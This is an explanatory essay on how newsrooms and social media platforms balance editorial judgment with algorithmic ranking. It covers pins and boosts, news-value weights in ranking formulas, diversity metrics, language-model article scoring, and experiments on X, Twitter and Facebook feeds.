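Schibsted has a good argument for letting software do more. A reader who visits at 11 a.m. sees a different page from one who visits at 3 p.m., so either may miss a story that editors considered essential. Software that tracks what each reader has seen can put the missed story back on that reader's page. This personalisation serves the editors' aim of having everyone see the same important news.

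Aftenposten also found a problem with ranking stories by all readers' combined clicks. Its average reader is a 55-year-old man, and stories that men over 55 liked kept rising to the top. It added collaborative filtering, which uses the habits of similar readers, and raised its weight in the ranking from 20% to 40% during 2024. Click-through among the young readers it was trying to reach rose by 29.2%. This agrees with the German result that general interest alone was a poor guide, especially for people with unusual tastes. Collaborative filtering does not help people who never visit, and Aftenposten's system makes no recommendations until a reader has been active enough.

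In a controlled test of the new filter, Aftenposten showed history articles 24.3% more often and parenting articles 21.7% more often. Schibsted's staff present this as a gain for readers whom the old ranking had neglected, but the figures count only how often the software displayed the articles. They don't measure how often people read the articles or were glad they had, or whether the filter served Schibsted's stated aim of "time well spent".

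### A pool that editors approve

Editors can also decide which stories are eligible and leave the order to software. The Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its homepage. It first creates a pool of eligible stories for each module, or block of the page. Editors either pick the stories by hand or set rules for a query that collects them automatically. The query can add a story that no editor has considered for that module. Digiday's *How publishers are experimenting with more homepage personalization sections* cites "In Case You Missed It" as a module whose pool editors choose.

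Schibsted argues that personalisation is much safer with a small pool of content, and that echo chambers are a more reasonable worry when YouTube's algorithm chooses from 800 million videos than when Aftenposten's ranks 80 articles. The small pool does rule out the worst material. But the German algorithm narrowed what people clicked on even though it also chose from about 80 articles that editors had selected.

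Even after an editor puts the hospital story in the pool, the software can show it to almost nobody. At VG, though, the software spread its choices more evenly than the editors did. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found a Gini index of 0.46 for the algorithm and 0.83 for the editors, who tended to pick articles with broad appeal. The index is 0 if every article appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all the appearances. The variety of subjects was about the same. Some of the difference in evenness comes from the system's rules, which prevented the algorithm from choosing anything an editor had already taken.

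### Pins, boosts and guaranteed exposure

The Times mostly ranks its pools of stories with a contextual bandit. This kind of algorithm tries out different stories, learns which ones people click, and shows those more often, taking into account details such as a reader's location and history. Editors worried that it would bury some stories, so the Times gave them several ways to intervene.

An editor can pin a story, which keeps it at the top for all readers until someone unpins it. In Nieman Lab's account, this is rather blunt. If the editor gets busy, a story that was urgent in the morning may still be at the top in the evening, and each pin leaves the software less to do. A boost is gentler because the story starts at the top and then moves down at a rate that editors set in advance, until the bandit takes over. Boosting works for a story whose importance fades predictably. But the hospital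 story would be sinking just as the minister responded at two o'clock, and an editor would have to notice and boost it again.

The Times also guarantees each story a minimum number of showings before the bandit begins to rank it by clicks. Editors and data scientists use experiments to set this minimum together, because raising it gives weak stories more exposure but tends to lower overall engagement.

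This resembles the German editors' practice of giving a topic a chance for about an hour. Giving each story a fixed number of showings is fairer than giving it a fixed hour, but the number has to be large enough. If 3% of readers would click on a story, there is about a one in twenty chance that nobody will click in the first 100 showings. After 10,000 showings, the measured click rate will almost always be between 2.6% and 3.4%. Even then, if the story was far down the page, the reader may have scrolled past without looking at it.

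Another part of the Times's system removed stories that a reader had seen several times without clicking, and the way it counted showings caused problems. For frequent visitors, the page changed so often that it felt like a slot machine, and some ran out of recommendations. Occasional visitors kept seeing the same old stories. The team changed the rule to count several showings close together as one, and to remove a story after a set period even if the reader has seldom seen it. The new rule still relies on the doubtful assumption that a reader who doesn't click isn't interested.

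The Times made this system permanent in the spring of 2024 for its features module, one of the most widely read parts of the homepage. Editors then had to make a third fewer daily updates. Yang reports that overall engagement rose and that readers made more use of the company's other products, such as Wirecutter and Cooking. These increases are good for the Times, and perhaps for some readers, but they don't measure whether readers were better informed.

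### Overrides and a record of them

An editor can overrule software only if she can see what it is doing. At the Times, a filter hid stories from people who had already read them. This meant reporters didn't see their own stories on the homepage and couldn't tell whether anyone else did. The Times built a browser extension that shows editors every eligible story and the versions of the page being tested. Another tool alerts them when a story is added to a pool or a headline changes.

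Amedia's team admits that it underestimated how much explanation editors would need. When Tønsbergs Blad tried a fully automated homepage, the developers stayed in contact with its editors minute by minute and quickly removed "stranger side effects", which the presentation doesn't specify. Such close contact is practical for one local newspaper but would be harder to keep up across Amedia's more than 120 titles.

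None of these accounts describes a log of overrides, which could record who pinned a story, when and why, and where the software would have put it. White's study of Mr. Gates depended on similar notes. With a log, a newsroom could find out whether its editors mostly step in to promote public affairs stories or their senior colleagues' work. It could also keep the software's order for a small random group of readers, then ask them and the readers who saw the editors' order what they had learned and whether they were glad to have read it, which click counts don't measure.

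A log could do harm if managers used it to count the clicks lost through each editor's decisions. Editors would soon learn to leave the software alone, much as Gawker's writers learned to post what had worked before. The log would also need to cover the people who write the ranking rules. *Bridging the tech-editorial gap*, a study of two Scandinavian news organisations, found that developers and data scientists held a powerful position and that their focus on performance clashed with journalists' values. A developer who changes how long an unread story stays on the page affects every story from then on, while an editor's pin moves one story for an afternoon. The developer may not regard the change as an editorial decision.

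## How can news values be written into a ranking system?

Pins and reserved slots protect one story at a time, and somebody has to remember to use them. If a newsroom wants importance to affect how every story is ranked, it has to express importance as a number and include it in the ranking formula.

There are plenty of other values it could choose. Gartry (2024), in *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news*, cites a review of 183 papers on news recommenders that identified 40 of them, including diversity, privacy and recency. Whichever value a newsroom picks, getting it into code takes about six steps:

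1. Name the value in terms that people can apply, such as "affects the health, money or safety of many people in our area".
2. Choose a measure, for example a scale from 0 to 1 with a sample story for each of several points.
3. Get a number for every story, either from an editor or from software that reads the text.
4. Decide how much that number counts against predicted clicks.
5. Test the new ranking against the old one on a random group of readers.
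6. Review it regularly, because people behave differently once a score affects them.

The measure chosen for a news value can miss much of what editors mean by it. For example, a newsroom may care about a hospital story because it holds managers to account, but end up scoring it by how many people live near the hospital.

### Trading clicks against news value

The simplest way to combine the two numbers is a weighted average:

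score = (1 − w) × click score + w × news value

Here w is the weight on news value, between 0 and 1. Suppose story A is a football transfer rumour, B is the hospital story and C is a report on pension rules.

| Story | Click score | News value | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (rumour) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| B (hospital) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
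| C (pensions) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The order is A, B, C when w is 0.2, and B, C, A when w is 0.5. The hospital story overtakes the rumour where their scores are equal:

0.9 − 0.7w = 0.6 + 0.2w, so w = 1/3

At that weight, a point of news value counts as much as half a point of click score. The rumour leads by 0.3 on clicks and trails by 0.6 on news value, so the two stories tie. The pensions report passes the rumour at a weight of about 0.42 and the hospital story at 2/3.

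Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 changes nothing on this page, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.45 moves the rumour from first place to last. A newsroom that sees no effect from one small change can't assume that the next will be harmless.

The effect of w also depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose cautious editors give the three stories news values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The rumour then stays on top at w = 0.5, and the hospital story doesn't pass it until w reaches 0.75. So an outlet can truthfully say that news value makes up half of its formula even when clicks almost entirely determine the ranking.

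### Who sets the weight

A newspaper can't find the right value of w by maximizing clicks, because the weight that brings in the most clicks will be close to zero if the click score is any good. Data scientists can estimate how many clicks the newspaper would lose with each increase in w, but whether the loss is worth accepting depends on what the newspaper is for, and its editors are responsible for that judgment.

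Aftenposten's ranking system gives each article several scores from 0 to 100 and takes their weighted average. According to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025), a data analyst, a product manager, a deputy manager from the news desk and the team behind the recommendation software of the newspaper's owner, Schibsted, chose the weights by hand. They reviewed the results with the newsroom as they went. Three of the paper's six authors work for Schibsted.

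| Score | Based on | Weight before personalisation | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popularity | Recent clicks | 50% | 40% |
| Recency | Publication time and the news value journalists set | 25% | 20% |
| Performance | Click-through rate on the front page | 25% | 20% |
| Personal relevance | Clicks by readers with similar habits | none | 20% |

News value and freshness therefore together make up a fifth of the personalised formula, and various kinds of clicks determine the other four-fifths. In December 2023, while the newspaper was testing these weights, Schibsted wrote that a story with high news value would rank high even for a reader with no interest in the subject. Its example was the invasion of Ukraine, which would also score well on popularity.

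For a football fan, the hospital story might score the full 100 for recency and news value, 40 each for popularity and performance, and 0 for relevance. Its total would be 44. A football story with 80 for popularity, 40 for recency, 70 for performance and 90 for relevance would get 72. With these weights, the fan will see the hospital story near the top only if an editor puts it there by hand. Aftenposten later doubled the weight on personal relevance, which presumably reduced the influence of news value further.

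The test ran for 34 days on about 58,000 subscribers. Personalisation raised the click-through rate by 14.6%, but clicks per reader rose by only 1.2%. The rest of the gain came from readers scrolling past 11.7% fewer articles each. Holzleitner and colleagues take this to mean that people found what they wanted with less effort, which is plausible, since readers abandoned no more articles than before and spent slightly longer on each. But readers who scroll less also come across fewer stories they weren't looking for. The test's five indicators of journalistic value covered variety of topics, coverage and popularity. None measured how many of the stories rated important by journalists each reader saw.

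### Editors score, software ranks

In the spring of 2015, journalists at the Stockholm newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, another Schibsted title, began by rating the news value of imaginary stories from 1 to 5, according to an account by the editor, Fredric Karén, that WAN-IFRA republished. A 4% fall in the stock market got 3.5, a proposal by the prime minister for more surveillance cameras in central Stockholm got 4, and the opening of a Strindberg play got 2.5. Karén thought it was easy to tell a minor traffic accident from a terrorist attack but hard to rate the stories in between. Reporters and editors then gave each finished story a news value and a short, medium or long lifetime, and software used both to position it on the front page, according to Storybench.

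Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, built a more detailed scale, in which an editor gives every audio clip three ratings before publication. Zachrison (2020), then in charge of developing the broadcaster's digital news, explains the ratings in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*.

- Magnitude: extraordinary, large, standard or light.
- Public service values: for example, whether the reporter was on location, whether people affected by the news speak in the clip, and whether it comes from an area the media rarely cover.
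- Lifespan: short for a traffic jam, long for an investigation, standard for most other clips.

Software turns the ratings into a score, which starts to fall as soon as the clip goes out. A major story might start with 25 points and lead the playlist, then rank below an average but newer story a couple of hours later. In this first version, ratings and freshness set the order, so w in the earlier formula was 1.

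Zachrison told Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison* that one aim was to standardise judgment, because 26 local stations couldn't have completely different ideas of what made a story important. But the local desks do the rating, to reduce the risk of a bias towards the big cities. They were cautious and rated most clips "standard", which gave the software little basis for ranking them, as in the rumour example.

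Staff have also found ways around the system. Gartry reports that some digital editors called it a "straitjacket" and pinned stories or altered publication times to keep them visible. Zachrison advises editors who dislike the order to change the ratings, perhaps because a story has proved bigger than it first seemed. That keeps editors in control, but a rating may then record where an editor wants a story to appear rather than how important she thinks it is. Anyone who later uses the ratings as data will have trouble telling the two apart.

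Swedish Radio's main evidence for the ratings has a similar problem. The broadcaster analysed 32,600 clips and found that those rated highly for both news value and public service values had 30–40% more listening, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024). But highly rated clips also get better positions in the playlist. To separate the effects of position and quality, Swedish Radio would have to shuffle the order for a small random group of listeners.

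A Danish regional news company tried fixed rules. Gartry draws on a 2023 study by Anna Schjøtt Hansen and Jannie Møller Hartley, who call the company MedieHuset, a pseudonym. Journalists set an expiry time for each article, so that a report of a road accident would disappear once the traffic cleared. Another rule required, for example, that at least half of each reader's recommendations be local. If a reader cares only about international football, giving local stories more weight may never be enough to put one in the reader's list, while a minimum guarantees several, even on days when little has happened locally. The company later abandoned the project except for a newsletter. Hartley blames departments that worked in isolation, too little support and unresolved editorial concerns, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the rules themselves were any good.

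### Variety and freshness at a Dutch newspaper

Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, report two studies at Het Financieele Dagblad, a financial newspaper in Amsterdam where they worked. The newspaper's recommender predicted clicks from 60 features of articles and readers, such as an article's length, its author and how many of its tags matched the reader's history. It retrained every night on data from the previous seven days.

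In the first study, they spent a month comparing the recommender's top five articles for each of 115 readers with the five that editors highlighted for everybody. They measured variety within a list by taking every pair of articles in it:

variety = Σ (1 − similarity of the pair) / number of pairs

Five articles make ten pairs. If three come from one section and two from another, four pairs match and six don't, so the list scores 0.6 for variety of sections. They measured change between one version of a list and the next as

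change = number of articles new to the list / length of the list

| Measure | Editors' five | Recommender's five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of sections | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Variety of tags | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| Variety of authors | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Variety of text | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Change, whenever the editors updated | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Change, whenever each list updated | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Share of the day's articles shown to one reader | 30% | 12% |
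| Share of the day's articles shown to all readers | 30% | 77% |

The recommender's lists covered more sections but fewer authors, probably because authorship was one of the features it relied on most. They changed less often than the editors' list, but each change was larger. Lu and colleagues also measured how far each list departed from what a person usually read. The editors' list departed more in tags and authors, and the recommender's lists more in the content of the text.

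In the second study, ease of computation partly determined which editorial value reached readers. Developers, data scientists and journalists met to decide what to build into the system. They settled on freshness and surprise, which seemed important and feasible, but tested only freshness. Variety would have been much harder to add, because the system can't score one article for variety without considering the others, and doing that for every visitor would have slowed the page down.

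The trial randomly assigned 1,108 volunteers to the ordinary ranking or to one that favoured newer articles:

new score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × freshness

freshness = 1 − 1 / (1 + log(1 + h))

The second ranking produced lists that changed more (0.98 against 0.95) and were slightly more varied and more surprising. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy by how near the top of the ranking the clicked articles appeared, with 1 as a perfect score. Accuracy fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in one of the three places where recommendations appeared, rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in another and fell from 0.498 to 0.474 in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the newspaper could favour fresh articles without losing accuracy.

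That conclusion is a little too strong. Accuracy fell in two of the three places, and with about 550 readers in each group, a small real loss could easily look like chance.

The formula also defines h, oddly, as the number of hours from the start of the trial to the article's publication, where one would expect the article's age. With natural logarithms, freshness rises from 0.41 for an article published an hour into the trial to 0.76 for one published a day in, but only from 0.843 at the end of day nine to 0.846 at the end of day ten. If the newspaper ran the formula as printed, being a day newer gave an article almost no bonus by the end of the trial, so the adjustment would have had little effect on the ranking and therefore on its accuracy.

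### Why the German and Dutch results differ

In the German trial, an algorithm that filled one slot narrowed the range of subjects people clicked on, while the Dutch recommender gave people more varied lists. These results can both be right because variety within a list is different from variety over time.

A recommender could show a reader one article each on banking, housing, energy, technology and tax every day for a month. Each day's list would get a perfect score for variety, but the reader would see only five subjects all month. Editors who run three stories on banking on Monday and three on transport on Tuesday would score lower each day but might still cover more subjects by the end of the month. The Dutch coverage figures fit this explanation. The newspaper published about 70 articles a day. Over the day, an individual reader's top five included about eight of them, while the editors'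 list included 21. Across all readers, the recommender's lists included about 54.

Lu and colleagues also compared what the 115 readers clicked before and after the recommender was introduced. The readers' daily clicks became more varied by section, from 0.48 to 0.51, but less varied by text. The comparison had no control group, the readers were keen volunteers, and the news changed between July and August. The German trial is better evidence of the effect on a single reader's clicks because it assigned visits at random. But its algorithm scored only subjects, while the Dutch one could recommend an article from an unfamiliar section because the reader liked its author.

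In Aftenposten's test, personalisation spread attention a bit more evenly across the newspaper's sections. That result pools all the readers in each group, so it can't show whether individuals read more widely. If half the readers read only sport and the other half only politics, attention would still be evenly split between the two sections.

### Measures drawn from theories of democracy

Whether it matters that people see different news depends on what the news is supposed to do for them. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) starts from four theories of the media's role in a democracy.

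- In the liberal theory, people are the best judges of what they need, so a recommender should follow their interests. If they mostly want cat videos and celebrity news, that is acceptable.
- In the participatory theory, citizens share responsibility for the common good. They needn't all read the same articles, but they should see the same topics, at a level of difficulty that suits them.
- In the deliberative theory, people should meet opposing views, put calmly, and work towards agreement.
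- In the critical theory, the media should draw attention to marginalised people, in emotional or provocative language if necessary.

From these they derive five measures. Calibration measures how far the recommendations differ from what the reader has read before. Fragmentation measures how little two readers' lists overlap in the events they cover, with the top positions counting most. Activation compares the emotional strength of the recommended articles with that of all available articles. Representation measures how far the mix of opinions shown is from a target mix. Alternative Voices measures how often the recommendations mention people from minority groups, compared with other people and with the available articles.

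| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration (topics) | Close to past reading | Further from it | | |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Activation | | Moderate | Low | High |
| Representation | | Opinions in proportion | Opinions equal | Proportions reversed |
| Alternative Voices | | Some emphasis | | Strong emphasis |

A blank means that the measure isn't central to that theory. The formula for Representation is

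Representation = Σ p(o) × log(p(o) / q(o))

where p(o) is the target share for opinion o and q(o) is its share in the recommendations. A perfect match scores 0. Suppose 80% of the opinions in the available articles on the hospital story back the health minister and 20% back the nurses' union.

| Shown (minister/union) | Participatory target (80/20) | Deliberative target (50/50) | Critical target (20/80) |
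| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 50/50 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 20/80 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0 |

The same list can be perfect under one theory and the worst of the three under another, so a newsroom can't call its recommender "diverse" without saying which theory it means. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave that decision to each media company, so their measures make a disagreement about values precise but don't resolve it.

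The metrics also treat the available articles as representative of society. If reporters never call the union, its opinions are missing from the pool, and a recommender that leaves them out still gets a perfect participatory score. Alternative Voices, as the paper acknowledges, counts mentions, so an article that disparages a minority counts as much as one that quotes its members. Getting the data is a harder problem, because software has to recognise who holds which opinion or who belongs to a minority, and in 2020 no method did this reliably.

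Later researchers have used substitutes that are easier to compute. *D-RDW* (2025) measures Representation by the political parties that appear in the recommendations. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) calculates Alternative Voices by comparing the frames of articles, meaning the angles from which they present their subjects, with those in the reader's history. That may be a useful measure of variety, but it no longer has much to do with minorities. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) describes a version of the measures that gives more weight to articles near the top of the list. Of the original five measures, only Fragmentation took order into account.

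Practitioners also disagree about what diversity means. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed 12 people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and asked each to choose a diverse set of five items from 15. Even among public service organisations in one country, ideas of diversity varied so much that the researchers think a standard definition is unlikely.

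A measure can be useful without being part of the ranking. The German public broadcaster ARD tested recommenders for its video service on public value as well as engagement, and simpler models matched or beat more advanced ones on both, according to NTNU's *News Recommendation Workshop at ACM RecSyS 2025*. At Aftonbladet, Schibsted's Swedish tabloid, a bot monitors the gender balance of the front page, according to Online News Association's *Sweden's Aftonbladet Built AI-Driven Editorial Tools and an Election Chatbot*. If the page is lopsided, editors can decide whether the day's news justifies it, which a weight in a formula can't do.

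### Scoring articles with a language model

Swedish Radio's editors have to rate hundreds of clips a day, and a group of European public broadcasters has given a similar job to a large language model. YEPnews' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* explains that the model scores every article in a shared news hub from 0 to 5 on four values: relevance across borders, attention to solutions, inclusion of voices that audiences rarely hear, and depth of analysis. Editors can see the criteria behind each score and correct it, and the system uses their corrections to improve. The broadcasters are testing it as a way to preselect articles from the thousands that arrive each day. The description gives no figures on how often editors agree with the scores.

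A common way to build such a scorer is to have experts rate a sample of articles and train a model to predict their ratings from the text. Before using the model to score other articles, the developers test it on rated articles that weren't in its training data. Capozza and colleagues describe a measure of political slant that Luca Braghieri and others trained this way and applied to nearly all the hard news that the 100 most-visited US outlets published online in 2019. About two-thirds of the variation in slant was between articles within the same outlet. If quality varies in a similar way, rating whole outlets for reliability would miss most of the variation, which is a good argument for scoring articles individually.

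Scoring articles for quality needn't cost a publisher money. Holzleitner and colleagues summarise a Japanese study of a popular news app, in which researchers sorted articles into quality levels with help from experts and some rules of thumb. Low-quality articles often drew many clicks, but people were less likely to finish them. In a trial with about a million users, restricting recommendations to high-quality articles increased clicks, conversions and sales for nearly every kind of advertising except dating apps and cars.

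A model trained on experts' ratings automates their judgment, including their mistakes. If the experts tend to give higher marks to articles that quote officials, the model will learn to do the same for every article it rates. Checking the model against more ratings by the same experts won't reveal the problem.

The objection applies more to mistakes that editors share than to their individual ones. Suppose each editor's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with an article's value to readers, as in the earlier examples, and any two editors' ratings have a correlation of 0.5. The average rating of five editors then has a correlation of about 0.39 with value, because some of their individual errors cancel out. A model whose ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with this average, and whose errors are random, has a correlation of about 0.35 with value. That is slightly better than any one of the editors,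 but reporting only the 0.9 would make the model seem much better at predicting value than it is.

Editors' corrections are also a weak check, since an editor who sees a 4 beside an article may leave it even if she would have given the article a 2. In a fairer test, several editors would rate a random sample of articles without seeing the model's scores. The broadcasters would then compare how much the model's scores differ from the editors' with how much the editors' scores differ from one another. To find out whether the ratings are any good, they would also need to ask people what they learned from highly rated articles.

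### Gaming the news value

Once a score decides where a story appears, people have a reason to raise that score. When w is 0.5, the transfer rumour in the first example comes last. If its reporter persuades the desk to rate its news value at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the rumour comes first. If all the reporter's colleagues do the same, ratings bunch together near the top of the scale, and clicks decide the order again.

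Reporters can also change the story to suit the criteria, which is partly what Swedish Radio wanted. Zachrison told Gartry that the ratings should influence a story from the start, because "you can't slap on an affected voice" five minutes before publishing. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on fieldwork at the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, found that reporters did spend less time at their desks and worked on sound that conveyed a sense of place and presence.

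Listeners may well have benefited. But a reporter can record two minutes outside the hospital without learning anything there, while a colleague who spends the week checking its waiting-time figures gets no credit for being on location. Paying by the click causes the same problem. Still, it is better to encourage hospital visits than exaggerated headlines, because a reporter who visits might find something out.

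The temptation to rate clips generously grows when managers use the scores to judge staff. *Managing Public Service*, a study of the same system, found that the broadcaster also used it to produce data on journalists' internal work. The later fieldwork describes continuous auditing and interventions by managers. If each local desk rates its own clips and a manager compares desks by their average rating for public service values, generous desks will look better than strict ones.

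Using a language model to score articles would stop desks from rating their own work, but writers could learn what raises its scores. A writer who knows that the European system rewards attention to solutions could add a hopeful last paragraph to every article. Being open about the criteria helps editors check the scores but also makes them easier to game. As an inexpensive safeguard, editors from another desk could rate a small random sample each month without seeing the original scores. If the original scores rise over the year and the second set doesn't, the original scores are probably inflated.

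## Do these practices carry over to social media feeds?

A newsroom ranks stories that it commissioned or bought and that an editor has usually already read, while a large social media platform ranks whatever people post. This and several other differences affect which newsroom practices a platform could adopt.

| | News site | Large social media feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who produces the items | Staff, freelancers and agencies | Anyone with an account |
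| How many there are | A few hundred a day | Millions a day |
| Who checks them first | An editor | Usually nobody |
| Main revenue | Subscriptions, advertising or public money | Advertising |
| Who decides what is good | Editors, by professional norms | Whoever sets the ranking weights |

Social media feeds contain too many items for editors to curate most of them by hand. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 9,386 Americans saw in their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, and collected 196 million items. An editor who spent five seconds on each item would need about 136 years of full-time work.

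Most of what people see in a feed isn't news. Capozza and colleagues cite smartphone data from the 2024 US election in which the median participant saw election-related terms for only 21 seconds a day. A scale of news values can rank a story about hospital waiting times above a transfer rumour, but it can't rank a cousin's wedding photographs. The news that does appear still matters, because social media accounted for over 30 times as much news exposure as news apps did.

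A platform's source of revenue affects how much it loses by annoying its users. Capozza and colleagues describe a model in which a platform funded entirely by advertising may gain from harmful content whenever that content raises engagement. A platform that charges for subscriptions has less reason to supply such content, because it needs users to renew. The newspaper in the paywall study could also see which subjects people would pay for, a signal that a free feed lacks.

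Platform staff also have no equivalent of editors' professional norms. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how a user's wish for connection becomes engagement for the recommender system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. At each step, people can do well on their own metric while losing sight of what the user wanted.

### What X's ranking amplifies

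The earlier finding that X's ranking amplifies values at odds with its users' own comes from *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users to rate 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed, which the algorithm ranks, and the posts available from accounts the person followed. The researchers used a language model to label the values each post expressed. They could then estimate which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed.

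Each user's own ranking of the values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts from followed accounts and −0.15 with what the algorithm amplified, so the algorithm tended to pick the posts that fitted users' values less well.

A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it describes how the algorithm changed a supply of posts that already leaned towards the user's values, so the finished feed could still fit those values better than a random sample of posts on X would. The labels are also noisy. For *Whose Values?* (2025), 1,079 people judged which values 5,211 posts expressed, and they often disagreed with one another and with language models. Epstein and colleagues used a model that adjusts for such differences between people. Any remaining random errors would normally pull a correlation towards zero, so they are unlikely to explain a negative one.

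The results also differed by party:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the amplification figure for Democrats was again clearly negative (−0.20), while the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04). So there is good evidence of misalignment for Democrats but not much for Republicans.

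Replies are a plausible cause. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue, and X's formula gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may therefore be shown more of them. But there is little evidence for this. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, from 149 people. If 6.8% of these interactions were replies, as in their data overall, there were only about 65. X has also changed its weights since then.

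For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked, for every post, whether the user wanted to see posts like it.

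The algorithm's posts did slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political posts did worse, by 0.18. These political posts were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about the other party. Engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to what people want from a feed in general, but a poor guide to what they want from political posts.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people who work on rankings, together representing seven large platforms. Many had similarly found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, and several said the relationship was stronger for politics and health.

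The relationship between engagement and quality is hard to measure using only the posts that a feed shows. Suppose the two are unrelated, and a post gets into the feed by being strong on either. Low-engagement posts will then get in only if they are good, so among the posts users see, quality will appear to fall as engagement rises. The participants knew about this problem and thought the negative relationship was often real anyway.

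### The editors Facebook removed

Facebook once had something close to a news desk. Software found topics for its Trending box, a short list of popular topics beside the main feed, and a team of contractors, many of them journalists, vetted and described them. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published claims by former contractors that the team had kept out stories popular with conservatives. Facebook said it had found no evidence of systematic bias, but in August it dismissed the team and left the choice to software. Within days the box promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook removed the box in 2018.

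One false story can't prove that Facebook's editors had been doing a good job, although an editor could have checked in a minute whether a television presenter still had her job. The clearer lesson is about whether readers have consented to editorial judgment. People who read the New York Times know that it has editors and choose to read what those editors pick. Many Facebook users probably took "trending" to mean that software had counted something, so the discovery that people were choosing stories looked like a scandal before anyone had established whether their choices were biased.

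The Trending team also dealt with only a few topics at a time. For the main feed, people can realistically judge sources or write rules that software applies to posts.

### Quality scores for sources

Facebook has used several scores of this kind, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Professional raters judged how well posts informed, connected or entertained people. A "broad trust" score measured whether a diverse range of people engaged with a source. Another score, "click gap", drew on how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere. Suppose two sites each get 100,000 visits a month from Facebook, but one gets another 400,000 from the rest of the internet and the other gets 5,000. The second site may offer readers little and just be good at attracting clicks on Facebook, or it may be a new local paper that few people have heard of yet.

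Rules like these resemble the news values in a newspaper's ranking formula, but the person who writes the rule never sees the posts, which leads to mistakes that an editor would catch. *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook* describes an experiment with posts that supported people trying to quit smoking. Posts that asked for likes or comments reached fewer of the page's own fans, because Facebook's penalty for engagement bait also applied to useful advice.

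Even an accurate score may do little for the average user. In a field experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers showed users about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, on both Facebook and Instagram. According to *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), this had no measurable effect on attitudes. Most users had seen little from these sources before, while a small minority had seen a lot. A filter might still help that minority, but an average across all users could easily hide the benefit.

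### Five new rankings during an election

Removing bad sources is the easier half of an editor's job. Stray and colleagues tested the other half, which is promoting good material that engagement ranking would leave near the bottom. They held a competition for new rankings, took three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025 a browser extension applied them to Facebook, Reddit and X for randomly chosen users:

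- Two rankings used Google's text classifiers to move up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion or reasoning. One of these also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- One brought in posts that contradict political stereotypes.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed, on subjects that matched the user's interests.

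The last of these is the closest to a newsroom practice, since it is a pool that people approved and software ranked.

On average, the five rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction offset about two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some would not consider an improvement.

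The evidence for this effect is modest. The researchers tested ten main outcomes. Assuming the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold even if the rankings had no effect. But all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and two earlier experiments found changes of 1.0 and 2.1 points. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effect might be larger if a platform made the same changes on every device.

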